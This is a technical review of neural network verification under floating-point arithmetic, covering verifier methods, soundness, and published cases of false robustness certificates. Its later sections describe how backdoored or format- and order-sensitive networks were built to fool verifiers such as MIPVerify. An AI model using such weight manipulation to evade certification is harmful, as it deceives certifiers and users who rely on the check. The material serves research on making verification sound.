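# Numerically sound verification of neural networks at scale: what floating-point failures exposed and what remains to be solved

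## Neural network verification and floating-point arithmetic

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove a property of a neural network for every input in a stated region, whereas testing can only sample the region. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft and proved, for instance, that the networks always advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. By 2025, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) counted more than a dozen verifiers. An annual competition, VNN-COMP, has compared such tools since 2020.

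Most verifiers reason about real numbers, but computers use a finite set of floating-point numbers and round the result of nearly every operation. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, stress that both the network and the verifier round, and that rounding in either can invalidate a guarantee. How much this matters depends on what the verifier computes and how large the rounding errors can grow.

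### The robustness problem

Much of this research concerns one property of classifiers, robustness. A classifier f takes an input x (for an image, the list of its pixel values), computes one score per class, and predicts the class c with the highest score. For any other class j and any input x′, the margin is the lead of c over j:

m_j(x′) = f_c(x′) − f_j(x′)

The network is robust at x within distance ε if

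m_j(x′) > 0 for every class j ≠ c and every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

A robustness certificate is a verifier's verdict that the network predicts the same class for every input within distance ε of a given input. The distance is usually the maximum norm, which lets each pixel change by up to ε independently, or the Euclidean distance. Some authors use the true label instead of the predicted class, so a misclassified input never counts as robust. Others keep correctness and robustness separate and report verified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier certifies.

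No classifier that predicts more than one class is robust everywhere, because some inputs lie arbitrarily close to the boundary between two classes (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021, *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*). Verifiers therefore usually check robustness one input at a time.

Jia and Rinard write the problem as a minimisation, where L\* is the smallest margin over any other class anywhere in the region. The network is robust exactly when L\* > 0, so a positive lower bound on L\* is enough to prove robustness. The same form covers many other properties. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) appends layers to the network so that any combination of linear inequalities on its outputs can be verified by checking whether one number stays positive.

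### Soundness and completeness

A verifier returns "true", "false" or "unknown". Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call it sound if the property holds whenever it returns "true", and complete if it returns "true" whenever the property holds. Neither is much use without the other. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound but certifies nothing. A program that searches for a counterexample and returns "true" when it finds none is complete, because a property that holds has no counterexamples, but its "true" does not prove that the property holds.

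Terminology varies between papers. Bunel and colleagues classify algorithms as unsound, incomplete or complete, so their "complete" means roughly what Szász and colleagues would call "sound and complete".

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) describes the geometry behind the distinction between complete and incomplete verifiers. As x′ ranges over the permitted region, the network's outputs form a set, usually with a complicated shape. A complete verifier works with that exact set, while an incomplete one encloses it in a larger, simpler set. If the simpler set contains no violation, the property holds. If it does contain one, the violation may lie outside the true set, so the result is inconclusive. The difference is smaller in practice because complete verifiers also leave some questions open when they reach their time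 limit.

These definitions don't specify whether "the property holds" refers to the network in exact real arithmetic (theoretical soundness) or to the network as a machine executes it (practical soundness).

### How verifiers reach a verdict

A toy network from Bunel and colleagues is small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −2 and 2, and two hidden units:

h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = −x₁ − x₂

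The values h₁ and h₂ each pass through a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so z₁ = max(h₁, 0) and z₂ = max(h₂, 0). The output is y = −z₁ − z₂, and the task is to prove that y > −5. Since h₂ = −h₁, the output equals −|x₁ + x₂|, which never falls below −4, so the property holds with a margin of 1.

**Interval bound propagation** computes an interval for each unit from the intervals in the previous layer. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, store each interval as a centre μ and a radius r. A layer with weight matrix W and bias b turns them into a new centre Wμ + b and a new radius |W|r, where |W| is W with each entry replaced by its absolute value. In the toy network both inputs have centre 0 and radius 2, so h₁ and h₂ have centre 0 and radius 2 + 2 = 4, and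 lie in [−4, 4]. ReLU never decreases, so the verifier applies it to the endpoints and finds that z₁ and z₂ lie in [0, 4]. In the last layer the centre is −2 − 2 = −4 and the radius is 2 + 2 = 4. The verifier concludes that y lies in [−8, 0], which is correct but too weak to prove y > −5.

The bound is loose because the method treats z₁ and z₂ as independent. The value −8 would need both to equal 4, but when one of them is positive the other is zero. The method takes only about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network. Gowal and colleagues took advantage of this by using the interval bound during training, so that the network adapted to it and the bound became tight. Their largest model, for ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, had a verified error rate of 93.87% when each pixel could change by up to 1/255. This is a poor result, though always guessing the same class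 would give an error rate of 99.9%.

**Linear relaxation** keeps some of the relations that intervals discard. CROWN, the method of Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, encloses each activation function between two straight lines. For a ReLU whose input may have either sign, the upper line joins the function's values at the two ends of the input interval; below, any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 will do. On [−4, 4] the upper line is h/2 + 2. Both ReLUs enter the output with weight −1, so a lower bound on y needs the upper lines:

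y ≥ −(h₁/2 + 2) − (h₂/2 + 2) = −(h₁ + h₂)/2 − 4

Now the verifier replaces h₁ and h₂ with their expressions in x₁ and x₂. The x₁ and x₂ terms cancel, leaving y ≥ −4, which proves the property. In a deeper network, the verifier repeats the substitution layer by layer until only the inputs remain. At each unit, it uses the upper or lower line depending on the sign of the accumulated coefficient.

DeepPoly, a closely related method, gives every neuron a numerical lower and upper bound, as well as a lower and upper bound written as affine expressions (weighted sums plus a constant) of other neurons. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) describes it this way and calls the repeated substitution back-substitution. Both methods, like interval bound propagation, belong to the bound propagation family. They scale reasonably well; in 2018 CROWN could bound a network of over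 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. The linear bound is exact for the toy network, but in general every ReLU whose input could be either positive or negative adds slack, and the slack accumulates with depth.

**Mixed-integer linear programming** (MILP) avoids the slack by describing each ReLU exactly. Tjeng and colleagues give an undecided ReLU a variable t that can only be 0 or 1. For z₁ in the toy network the constraints are

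z₁ ≥ 0, z₁ ≥ h₁, z₁ ≤ 4t, z₁ ≤ h₁ + 4(1 − t)

Setting t = 0 forces z₁ = 0, and setting t = 1 forces z₁ = h₁. A general-purpose solver then searches for inputs that violate the property. Tjeng and colleagues compute bounds such as −4 and 4 with interval arithmetic first, then with slower methods where tighter bounds are worth the extra time. Many ReLUs have inputs whose sign is fixed over the whole region, so they need no t. This is largely why the verifier could handle networks with over 100,000 ReLUs. For one classifier of handwritten digits, it settled every test image at ε = 0.1. An adversarial example (a nearby input that the network misclassifies) existed for 4.38% of the images, and the verifier certified that the rest had none.

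**Satisfiability modulo theories** (SMT) treats the same question as a logic problem. The verifier gives a solver the network, the region and the negation of the property, and if no values satisfy all three, the property holds. The naive encoding splits every ReLU into an active and an inactive case, which can mean 2^n subproblems for n ReLUs, or about 2 × 10^90 for each of the aircraft networks, which have 300 ReLUs. Katz and colleagues instead extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. Their algorithm lets a candidate solution temporarily violate some ReLU relations, repairs them one at a time, and splits a unit into cases only occasionally. The worst case remains bad, since they also show that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete.

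**Branch and bound** combines quickly computed bounds with case splits. When the bounds for a region are inconclusive, the verifier splits the problem, either by dividing the input region or by fixing the sign of one ReLU's input, and bounds each part again. It discards a part once the lower bound proves the property there. Splitting the toy network on the sign of h₁ gives two cases. If h₁ ≥ 0, then h₂ ≤ 0 and z₂ = 0, so y = −h₁ ≥ −4; the other case is symmetric. Bunel and colleagues showed that several earlier SMT and MILP verifiers fit this scheme. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) explains that bound propagation alone is incomplete and that branching makes it complete. The scheme also suits graphics processors, which can bound many parts at once.

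**Lipschitz certification** bypasses the individual units. A Lipschitz constant L of the margin is a number such that moving the input by a distance d changes the margin by at most L·d. If the margin at x is more than L·ε, no input within ε can bring it down to zero. The whole check is therefore

m_j(x) > L_j · ε for every class j ≠ c

as Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, states it for Euclidean distance. When only a constant L for the network's full output vector is available, the guaranteed radius is the smallest margin divided by L√2, the form in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), because the difference between two outputs can change √2 times as fast as the vector that contains them.

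The constant usually comes from the spectral norms of the weight matrices. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors, so the product of the layers' norms is an upper bound on L. The two layers of the toy network have norms 2 and √2, which gives L ≤ 2√2. The square of permitted inputs fits in a circle of radius 2√2 around the origin. At the origin, y = 0, which is 5 away from the forbidden value −5. The check requires 5 > 2√2 × 2√2 = 8, so it fails. With the true constant, √2, the right-hand side would be 4 and the check would pass.

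This kind of overestimate is severe for ordinary networks. Leino and colleagues addressed this by training networks to have small constants and large margins. A constant that holds over the whole input space needs to be computed only once, so certifying each additional input takes almost no computation. Murray reports that the check takes milliseconds per input, and that recent work has applied it to models with a billion parameters.

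### Floating-point numbers

A floating-point number has the form s · 2^e, where the significand s carries the sign and a fixed number of binary digits, and the exponent e places the binary point. The two common formats are single precision (float32) and double precision (float64). Szász and colleagues list 1 sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 23 significand bits for float32, and 1, 11 and 52 for float64. Murray counts 24 and 53 significand bits. The difference is the leading digit of a normal significand, which is not stored because it is always 1, but still counts toward the precision p.

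Because precision is fixed, the gaps between neighbouring floating-point numbers grow with the numbers. From 2^k up to 2^(k+1), the gap is 2^(k−p+1). In float32, it is about 10^-7 just above 1 and exactly 2 between 2^24 and 2^25. If the exact result of an operation falls in a gap, it is rounded, by default to the nearest representable number. If two are equally near, the one whose last significand digit is 0 is chosen. The error is then at most half a gap, or 2^(k−p). Since the result is at least 2^k, the relative error of one rounded operation is at most 2^-p, which is called the unit roundoff u.

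| Format | Precision p | Unit roundoff u | Smallest positive number | Largest finite number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float16 | 11 | 2^-11 ≈ 4.9 × 10^-4 | 2^-24 | 65,504 |
| float32 | 24 | 2^-24 ≈ 6.0 × 10^-8 | 2^-149 | ≈ 3.4 × 10^38 |
| float64 | 53 | 2^-53 ≈ 1.1 × 10^-16 | 2^-1074 | ≈ 1.8 × 10^308 |

The relative bound fails at both ends of the range. Near zero, the exponent reaches its minimum (−126 in float32), and evenly spaced subnormal numbers, whose leading digit is 0, fill the remaining gap. A result in this gap can lose most or all of its digits, so only an absolute bound of half the smallest positive representable number holds. Some runtimes replace subnormal results with zero. At the other end, a result too large for the format overflows to infinity, and subtracting infinity from infinity gives "not a number". Overflow takes extreme values in float32, but in float16 even 300 ×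 300 is too large.

Rounding always towards −∞ or always towards +∞ can produce an error as large as the whole gap between adjacent floating-point numbers, which doubles the relative error bound to 2u. Interval computations use both modes to round outward, with lower bounds rounded down and upper bounds rounded up. The verifier in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) does this.

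Rounding also breaks a law of ordinary arithmetic. Addition of real numbers is associative: the grouping of the terms does not affect the sum. Szász and colleagues give the example

2^24 + 1 − 2^24

The result of a floating-point calculation can depend on the number format and the order of operations. In float32, evaluating 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 from left to right gives 0 instead of 1. Float32 numbers just above 2^24 are 2 apart, so 2^24 + 1 falls halfway between 2^24 and 2^24 + 2. The tie rounds to 2^24, and the subtraction then leaves 0. If the program subtracts first, computing 2^24 − 2^24 + 1, float32 gives 1. Float64 can represent 2^24 + 1 and also gives 1, but the same error occurs with larger numbers, where 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0.

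### The standard error model and the dot product

To prove anything about a rounded computation one needs a bound that holds whatever the numbers are. The standard model supplies it for a single operation. Write fl(·) for the computed value and ∘ for addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. If the result does not overflow, then

fl(a ∘ b) = (a ∘ b)(1 + d) + e, with |d| ≤ u

Here d is the relative error, and e is the absolute error of a subnormal result. Under rounding to nearest, e is at most half the smallest positive number of the format, or 2^-150 in float32. Both errors depend on a and b, and the model only bounds them. For addition and subtraction e is zero, because a sum of two floating-point numbers that lands in the subnormal range is exactly representable. The model applies only if no overflow occurs, which Murray's method has to prove separately before using the model.

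A network spends most of its arithmetic on dot products, in which a unit multiplies each of its n inputs z₁, …, z_n by a weight w₁, …, w_n and adds up the results. (The ReLU that follows adds no error, since it returns either its input or zero; sigmoid and tanh do add some.) The error of the dot product follows from the model by counting. Leave e aside for a moment. Each product w_i z_i picks up one factor (1 + d) when the computer multiplies, and another each time it takes part in an addition. Adding n products takes n − 1 additions, so no product can pick up more than n factors in all. Every factor lies between 1 − u and 1 + u. Multiplied together, n of them differ from 1 by at most

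γ_n = (1 + u)^n − 1

The computed dot product is therefore the sum of the terms w_i z_i (1 + g_i), where no g_i exceeds γ_n in size, and the total error obeys

|fl(w·z) − w·z| ≤ γ_n (|w₁||z₁| + … + |w_n||z_n|) + (1 + γ_n) n e_max

where e_max is the limit on |e|. The last term collects the absolute errors of the n products, each of which the later additions can inflate slightly. In float32 with n = 1,000 it comes to about 7 × 10^-43, and it seldom matters.

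The count does not depend on how the computer groups the additions, so the bound holds for any summation order, even an unknown one. It does assume that the software computes the dot product directly. Winograd convolution, a faster method that some libraries use, rearranges the calculation into different products and sums. Jia and Rinard note that it has higher numerical error, and that verifiers that account for rounding had done so only for direct dot products.

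When n·u is small, γ_n is close to n·u. For 1,000 terms, it is about 6 × 10^-5 in float32 and 10^-13 in float64. In float16 it is 0.63, and at 2,048 terms it reaches 1.7, which allows an error larger than the sum of the products' absolute values. Textbooks often replace γ_n with the simpler n·u/(1 − n·u), which is valid only for n·u < 1. Murray keeps the exact form, which remains valid when n·u ≥ 1, although the bound is then too weak to be useful.

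The error bound multiplies γ_n by the sum of the absolute products, which can be far larger than the dot product itself. The earlier example, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, is a dot product with weights 1, 1 and −1, and its true value is 1. The absolute products add up to 2^25 + 1, and γ₃ is about 3 × 2^-24, so the bound allows an error of roughly 6. The actual error is 0 in one order of summation and 1 in another, where the computed result is 0 instead of 1. Trained layers have weights of both signs, and their products cancel in the same way. A unit whose large terms nearly cancel can return a small number with an error proportional to the large terms.

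## Which network a verdict covers, and how verdicts have failed

A file of trained weights defines different functions depending on how the arithmetic is done. The function a computer evaluates differs from the one defined by exact arithmetic, and it can change with the number format, the software library and even the number of inputs processed at once. A "true" verdict therefore means little unless one knows which function it covers.

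### Four targets of proof

A proof can have any of four targets.

| Target | What "true" promises |
|---|---|
| The exact network | The property holds in real arithmetic, without rounding. |
| One execution | The property holds for one number format, one rounding rule and one order of operations, all fixed in advance. |
| One environment | The property holds for every execution that a stated deployment environment permits. |
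| Every environment | The property holds whatever format, hardware and software the user chooses. |

Theoretical soundness concerns the exact network, while practical soundness concerns the network as it runs. If the deployment environment always performs the same operations in the same order, a practically sound verifier has to cover only that execution. Otherwise it has to cover every execution the environment permits.

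A proof for every environment covers each particular environment, and a proof for one environment covers each execution within it. Neither implication holds in reverse, because another execution may round differently.

A proof about the exact network does not, on its own, imply anything about an execution, nor does a proof about an execution imply anything about the exact network. Suppose the exact margin at some input is 10^-9 and rounding can move the computed margin by 10^-7. The exact network predicts the right class, but the computer may not. If the exact margin is −10^-9, the computer may be right where the exact network is wrong. To get from one proof to the other, a verifier also needs a deviation bound, which limits how far rounding can move the outputs. If the exact margin throughout the region exceeds the largest change in margin that this bound allows, the computed margin is also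 positive.

A guarantee for literally every environment is unattainable, because a number format with a two-bit significand is an environment, and few networks would work correctly in it. Such a guarantee is useful only when restricted, for instance to all summation orders in float32, and it then covers one very permissive environment. Szász and colleagues expect that any practically sound verifier will have to make strong assumptions about the deployment environment, because verification would otherwise require a prohibitive amount of computation.

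A verifier that uses exact arithmetic removes its own rounding errors but not the network's, so its verdict is still about the exact network. The verdict would apply to the deployed network only if that network also ran in exact arithmetic. Szász and colleagues list the belief that an exact verifier is enough among the misunderstandings they often meet. Jia and Rinard considered replacing the usual MILP solver with an exact one that works on rational numbers, but knew of no deep learning library that offered exact inference to match it. They also noted that nobody had studied how fast such a solver would be on computations of this size, and that every step in preparing the problem, such as bounding each unit, would have to be exact as well.

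Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, go further and call the pursuit of precision the wrong direction. They argue that each rounding in the deployed network is another non-linearity that a verifier has to model, just as it models a ReLU. A verifier that merely uses higher precision than the network is similarly flawed, because the network may make a rounding error that the verifier's arithmetic does not reproduce.

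### The deployed verification problem

Szász and colleagues turned practical soundness into a precise problem. For an input x\*, let m(x) be the list of exact margins of its predicted class over the other classes. The theoretical problem, in their version, is to prove

m(x) ≥ 0 for every x with ‖x − x\*‖ ≤ ε.

Now let E stand for the deployment environment, X for the inputs that E can represent, and r(x, E) for the set of all margin lists that E can produce from x. The deployed problem is to prove

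z ≥ 0 for every x in X with ‖x − x\*‖ ≤ ε, and for every z in r(x, E).

The restriction to X makes the region smaller. A violation that occurs only at a point between two neighbouring floating-point numbers counts against the exact network but not against the deployed one, which can never receive that input. If a program rounds the distance ‖x − x\*‖ when computing it, this may change which points near the edge count as inside the region. Szász and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the region as the representable points of the exact region.

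The set r(x, E) of possible outputs replaces a single output. In the earlier float32 sum 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, adding 2^24 and 1 first gives 0, while either of the other two orders gives 1. An environment that may use any of these orders has the output set {0, 1}, although the exact answer is 1. The set includes every output with a probability above zero, however small. An environment that misclassifies an input once in a billion runs therefore violates the property, as does one that always misclassifies it.

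Rounding can also create ties. An exact margin slightly below zero may round to zero, and the deployed network then satisfies the condition z ≥ 0 where the exact network violates it. Under the stricter definition, which requires a positive margin, a tiny positive margin can round to zero, so the deployed network violates the property where the exact network satisfies it. The program's prediction in a tie depends on its tie-breaking rule, so a complete specification has to include that rule.

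The deployed network can differ from the trained one even before it does any arithmetic, because its number format may be unable to represent the trained weights exactly.

For a deployed network, completeness is easier to achieve than soundness. A search for counterexamples achieves completeness if it runs the deployed implementation rather than a model of it. Interval arithmetic that follows the machine's order of operations is sound for that one execution, but it generally does not cover the other orders an environment may use. Szász and colleagues knew of no verifier that was sound for an environment whose order varies from run to run, although the manual for the ERAN toolkit claimed that ERAN was.

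### The implementation gap

Cordeiro and colleagues describe the same difficulty in software engineering terms and call it the implementation gap. Verifiers usually read a network from a file in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a common format for trained models, and the proof applies to the network in that file. The software that eventually runs may be the original program or another program that loads the file, and no tool translates the guarantee back. Cordeiro and colleagues write that most publications on verification assume the guarantee carries over.

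Part of the gap has nothing to do with rounding. Converting a network to ONNX is still largely manual work that nobody verifies, and any mistake in it separates the verified network from the deployed one. The rest of the gap comes from several sources:

- The ONNX file does not record the order of operations.
- Parallel hardware can add the same terms in a different order from one run to the next.
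- Software may choose the algorithm for a layer while the program runs. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a report of convolutions on graphics processors that alternated between four algorithms, among them the Winograd method.
- Some frameworks rewrite the network to save time or memory, for instance by fusing two layers into one.
- Standard mathematical libraries often do not round functions such as the exponential correctly, and each library errs in its own way.
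- Programmers rearrange formulas to avoid overflow. The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, has the same exact value after a constant is added to every score, but not the same rounded value.

Cordeiro and colleagues quote two measurements of the combined effect. One is a 2.9% difference in accuracy when researchers repeated a training run on different platforms, and the other is a 6% difference across a whole image-recognition pipeline. The first includes everything that can diverge during training, and the second includes camera noise and image processing. A verifier receives a network whose weights are already fixed, so the relevant gap is the rounding difference between two executions of that network, which is normally far smaller.

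The gap can also produce false alarms. A verifier that reasons about real numbers may report a counterexample that the floating-point network classifies correctly, as has happened on some VNN-COMP benchmarks. A user can discover a false alarm by running the network on the reported input, but when a verifier wrongly reports that a property holds, it gives no input to run.

### What a specification has to state

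If a verdict depends on the arithmetic, the query should specify the arithmetic. Until recently, VNN-LIB, the standard query language and the one used in VNN-COMP, had no way to do this. It expresses a property as a list of inequalities on a network's inputs and outputs, and version 1.0 had no number types. A query could be read as being about real numbers or about float32, and the standard allowed both readings. The ONNX documentation was no more precise. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, it described the convolution operator in a single sentence and referred readers to other software for details of several operators.

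Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, give the language a formal grammar, a type system and a mathematical meaning, and they checked the consistency of the whole with the proof assistant Agda. The author of a query now declares a type and a shape for every input and output, as in

(declare-input X float32 [1,10])

Both sides of a comparison must have the same type, and so must all terms of a sum, including any constants. Adding a float16 number to a float32 number is therefore an error, although converting the float16 number to float32 would lose no information. The declared type determines what a comparison or a sum in the query means, so "less than" between two float32 values is the floating-point comparison.

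A strict standard would have excluded most existing verifiers, since they ignore rounding, so Roy and colleagues added a special type, *real*. A query that uses this type must use it throughout. Whoever writes such a query explicitly permits the verifier to ignore rounding and accepts that the verdict may be false for the network that runs. The type doesn't make verdicts more reliable, but it records that the target was the network computed in exact arithmetic.

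The new types leave part of the problem open, because declaring float32 specifies the number format but not the summation order or the convolution algorithm. VNN-LIB 2.0 leaves the meaning of the network to an external "network theory", Roy and colleagues' term for a description of the model format that assigns each model one mathematical function. ONNX has no such formal description yet. A working group formed in 2024 to write one for a subset of the format, but by 2026 it had announced no release date. One function per model also suits only a proof about one execution, since in an environment that may sum in several orders, each input has a set of possible outputs.

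Jia and Rinard had already recommended that sound verifiers state which inference implementations their results hold for. Cordeiro and colleagues propose having a compiler check that the implementation matches the specification. In a language with sufficiently expressive types, the compiler would reject a floating-point implementation of a specification that assumes real numbers, because the programmer would have to prove that floating-point numbers obey the laws of real arithmetic, which they do not.

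### A verdict that was false even for the exact network

Researchers have published failures for several of these targets. In the most basic kind, the verdict is wrong about the exact network. Zombori and colleagues produced such a verdict with MIPVerify, the complete MILP verifier of Tjeng and colleagues.

Verification relied on the solver's floating-point arithmetic being accurate enough, and it was not. The solver combines terms in an order that depends on its own heuristics, many of them proprietary, and the verifier cannot control that order. The network and the verifier both used float64, so a format mismatch did not cause the failure.

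The test network was a handwritten-digit classifier to which the researchers had added a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input pattern. MIPVerify reported that 4.38% of the test images had an adversarial example within a distance of 0.1, the same figure as for the classifier without the backdoor. The correct figure was 100%, because the pattern could be added to any image without exceeding that distance. On a much smaller network, the commercial solvers Gurobi and CPLEX and the open-source solver GLPK all gave the wrong answer at every setting the researchers tried.

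Szász and colleagues later tested ten configurations of eight verifiers on the same backdoored classifier. Eight configurations gave a result, and three of those, MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly, missed the backdoor. All three rely on numerical optimisation in some form. The verifiers that only propagate bounds with careful rounding found the backdoor, so this failure comes from the solver and can be remedied within the verifier.

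### Ordinary networks at the edge of a certificate

Jia and Rinard also tested MIPVerify without modifying the networks. They trained two in the usual way for robust classifiers, one on handwritten digits (MNIST) and one on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). The verifier certified 94.63% of the digit images when each pixel could change by up to 0.1, and 44.73% of the photographs when the limit was 2/255.

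This time the broken assumption concerned how the network is executed. A MIPVerify certificate does not specify which program runs the network, and PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, offered at least five ways to compute a convolution, each with its own rounding errors. The researchers took 32 certified images from each of two data sets. For each image and each of the five implementations, they searched within the certified distance for an input that the implementation would assign to a different class. They found one in 82 of the 320 cases.

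The photographs accounted for 66 of the 82 and the digits for 16. Winograd convolution contradicted the verifier in 32 of its 64 cases, and each of the other four implementations did so in 8 to 18. So a certificate for the same weights can be false under one convolution algorithm while nobody finds a violation under another.

The figure of 82 out of 320 doesn't estimate the share of bad certificates on ordinary test images, because the certified inputs lay at the very edge of what MIPVerify would certify. There, the smallest margin in the region was close to zero and a tiny error could change the result. The count could also be too low, since many of the 238 remaining cases ended when the verifier ran out of time, which leaves open whether a violation existed. The experiment also doesn't separate rounding in the verifier from rounding in the network's own execution. Gurobi works in float64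 internally, so some of the verdicts may have been false for the exact network too.

On the same digits, by contrast, CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original images but none of the 32 inputs at the edge. It avoided certifying the edge inputs because the slack in its bounds happened to exceed the rounding error. When Jia and Rinard also chose the network's weights, CROWN certified a network even though the outputs of all five implementations contradicted the certificate.

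Adding a safety margin, for example by verifying at a distance of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999, protects against rounding error only if someone has proved that the margin is large enough. Jia and Rinard reject this remedy because it comes with no such guarantee. How far rounding moves the outputs depends on the network, and whoever supplies the weights can make the effect larger.

### An exact verifier and a rounded network

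Murray avoided rounding in the verifier by examining Tobler and colleagues' Lipschitz certifier, which computes in exact rational arithmetic and has a machine-checked proof of correctness. Its certificates hold for the network as computed in exact arithmetic, so any failure must come from the assumption that the deployed network behaves the same way.

Murray found certified inputs with a differently classified input inside the certified distance on all three float32 models for which Tobler and colleagues had reported results. He stopped at 30 pairs per model and confirmed each pair with a separate check in exact arithmetic. The overestimate in the Lipschitz constant, which had given some reason to expect no failures, did not always absorb the rounding.

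In float32, the distances ranged from about 4 × 10^-8 to 2 × 10^-6, at least 70,000 times smaller than the models' standard certified distances of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141. They rose to between 4 × 10^-4 and 9 × 10^-3 when Murray ran the same models in float16, and fell to between 10^-16 and 5 × 10^-15 in float64, as one would expect if rounding alone were responsible. The float32 cases pose a negligible practical danger, but even one false certificate refutes the claim that the certificates hold for the network as it actually runs.

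### Formats and orders that the verifier did not consider

Szász and colleagues asked whether verifiers cover the environments in which a network might run. They prepared digit classifiers that behave normally in some environments and misclassify almost everything in others. The change of environment alone causes the failure, without any special input. One network had a test accuracy of 98.11% in some environments and 0.11% in others.

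Two of the networks reacted to the number format, one misbehaving in float32 and the other in float64. Three reacted to the summation order. The researchers ran these three in eight environments, combining two software libraries (PyTorch and Flux), two kinds of processor, and batches of one or ten images. They then tested the ten verifier configurations on the networks, using the first 100 test images. A configuration passed only if it detected the misbehaviour every time and so certified no image.

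| Test | Where the network misbehaved | Configurations that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | In one of the two formats | 10 of 10 |
| Summation order, easiest | In 5 of 8 environments | 0 of 10 |
| Summation order, intermediate | In 1 of 8 environments | 6 of 10 |
| Summation order, hardest | In none of the 8 environments | 10 of 10 |

The failed verdicts relied on the false assumption that results from one floating-point format and one order of operations hold for all others. Each verifier ran in its own environment, usually in float64 on a CPU, without information about where the network would run. Changing only the batch size could change a network's accuracy. With PyTorch on a GPU, the network from the easiest order test was 0.11% accurate on single images and 98.11% accurate on batches of ten.

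The four configurations that passed the intermediate test were DeepPoly, DeepZ, RefinePoly and RefineZono. Szász and colleagues attribute this to luck, since these verifiers may use wider intervals or may happen to add terms in an order that covers the bad result. Their theorems show that the methods give no guarantee.

The weight the last row deserves depends on the target. The hardest network behaved normally in all eight environments and in exact arithmetic. A certificate for it was therefore true of the exact network and consistent with everything the researchers observed. It was false only as a claim about every possible summation order. Szász and colleagues defend this demanding standard by arguing that hardly anyone can list the orders a complicated environment might use, so a verifier should account for all of them. That is reasonable for a user who knows nothing about the environment.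 For a user who can fix the order, the failures on the number format and intermediate order tests are stronger evidence, because the network misbehaved on common software in those tests.

### Are the cases contrived?

Most of these failures were built on purpose, so a practitioner may fairly ask whether they are relevant to a network that nobody tampered with.

Murray's work contains the best evidence for the sceptic. After the search at minute distances, he tested the certificates as a user would. He took ordinary test images that the exact certifier certifies at the standard distance and looked for another image within that distance that the float32 network classifies differently. He found none on the three naturally trained models. Rounding errors can contradict a certificate only if they exceed both the amount by which the image passed the check and the amount by which the check overestimates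 the danger, and in these models they were far too small. Zombori and colleagues found a similar stability in their original digit classifier. Random relative changes of up to 10^-9 in every weight, much larger than a float64 rounding error, changed neither its accuracy nor the verifier's answer for any test image.

Murray's search covers only three small models in float32, and it is incomplete, so failing to find a contradiction does not prove that none exists. The margin also shrinks at lower precision. In float32, the largest distance at which he found a contradiction was about 70,000 times smaller than the smallest standard distance, but in float16 it was only about 16 times smaller. Numerical failures can also occur without an adversary. Jia and Rinard mention earlier reports that Reluplex and MIPVerify occasionally gave incorrect results on large benchmarks, and that MIPVerify returned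 "not a number" for networks with some connections pruned.

Murray then tested the sceptic's argument directly. He changed the weights of the three models to enlarge their rounding errors while keeping the models essentially the same for the exact certifier. The digit model's rounding errors grew by about six orders of magnitude, but its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at the standard distance. For 24 of those certified images (0.25%), Murray found an image within that distance that the float32 network classified differently. For the models trained on Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, the counts were 204 (2.5%) and 370 (7.9%), and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. These counts are all lower bounds. The images he found had pixel values on the usual scale of 256 steps, so restricting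 the certifier to real image files would not have helped.

The evidence so far suggests that failures are rare in naturally trained float32 networks, but that does not make the certificates safe to rely on. A certifier that uses real arithmetic issued nearly the same certificates for the natural and the altered models. The natural models' certificates were trustworthy because their rounding errors were small, which the certifier did not check.

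The risk from rounding depends on who supplies the network and its inputs. A team that trains its own network, runs it in float32 and meets only natural inputs faces little risk from rounding and far more from inputs outside the certified regions. The risk from rounding is greater if strangers choose the inputs, because they can search for the edge of a certified region. A complete verifier is more exposed to this than a loose one, since it certifies inputs right up to the network's decision boundary.

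Verifier errors are most serious when the weights come from an untrusted source. Jia and Rinard describe a user who accepts a network from outside because a verifier found it robust. Zombori and colleagues consider an official body that certifies AI systems before they go into use. In both cases, the supplier has a reason to make the verifier err and controls the weights on which the verifier's rounding errors depend. The supplier often also runs the certified system and so chooses the order of operations, which the certificate does not specify. An attacker without that control needs to know something about the deployment environment, though in the experiments of Szász and colleagues, knowing the number format was enough.

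Zombori and colleagues propose that such a body add a tiny random change to every weight before verification, which takes little computation. In about half of the altered copies of their network, the change permanently disabled the backdoor. In copies where the backdoor survived, MIPVerify now detected it for 98.3% of the test images when the relative change was at most 10^-9, and for 75.85% when it was at most 10^-3. The body can repeat the procedure with new random changes, or approve the altered copy in place of the original. The precaution targets one known weakness of one kind of verifier, and Zombori and colleagues expect other numerical attacks to get past it.

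## Rounding inside the verifier

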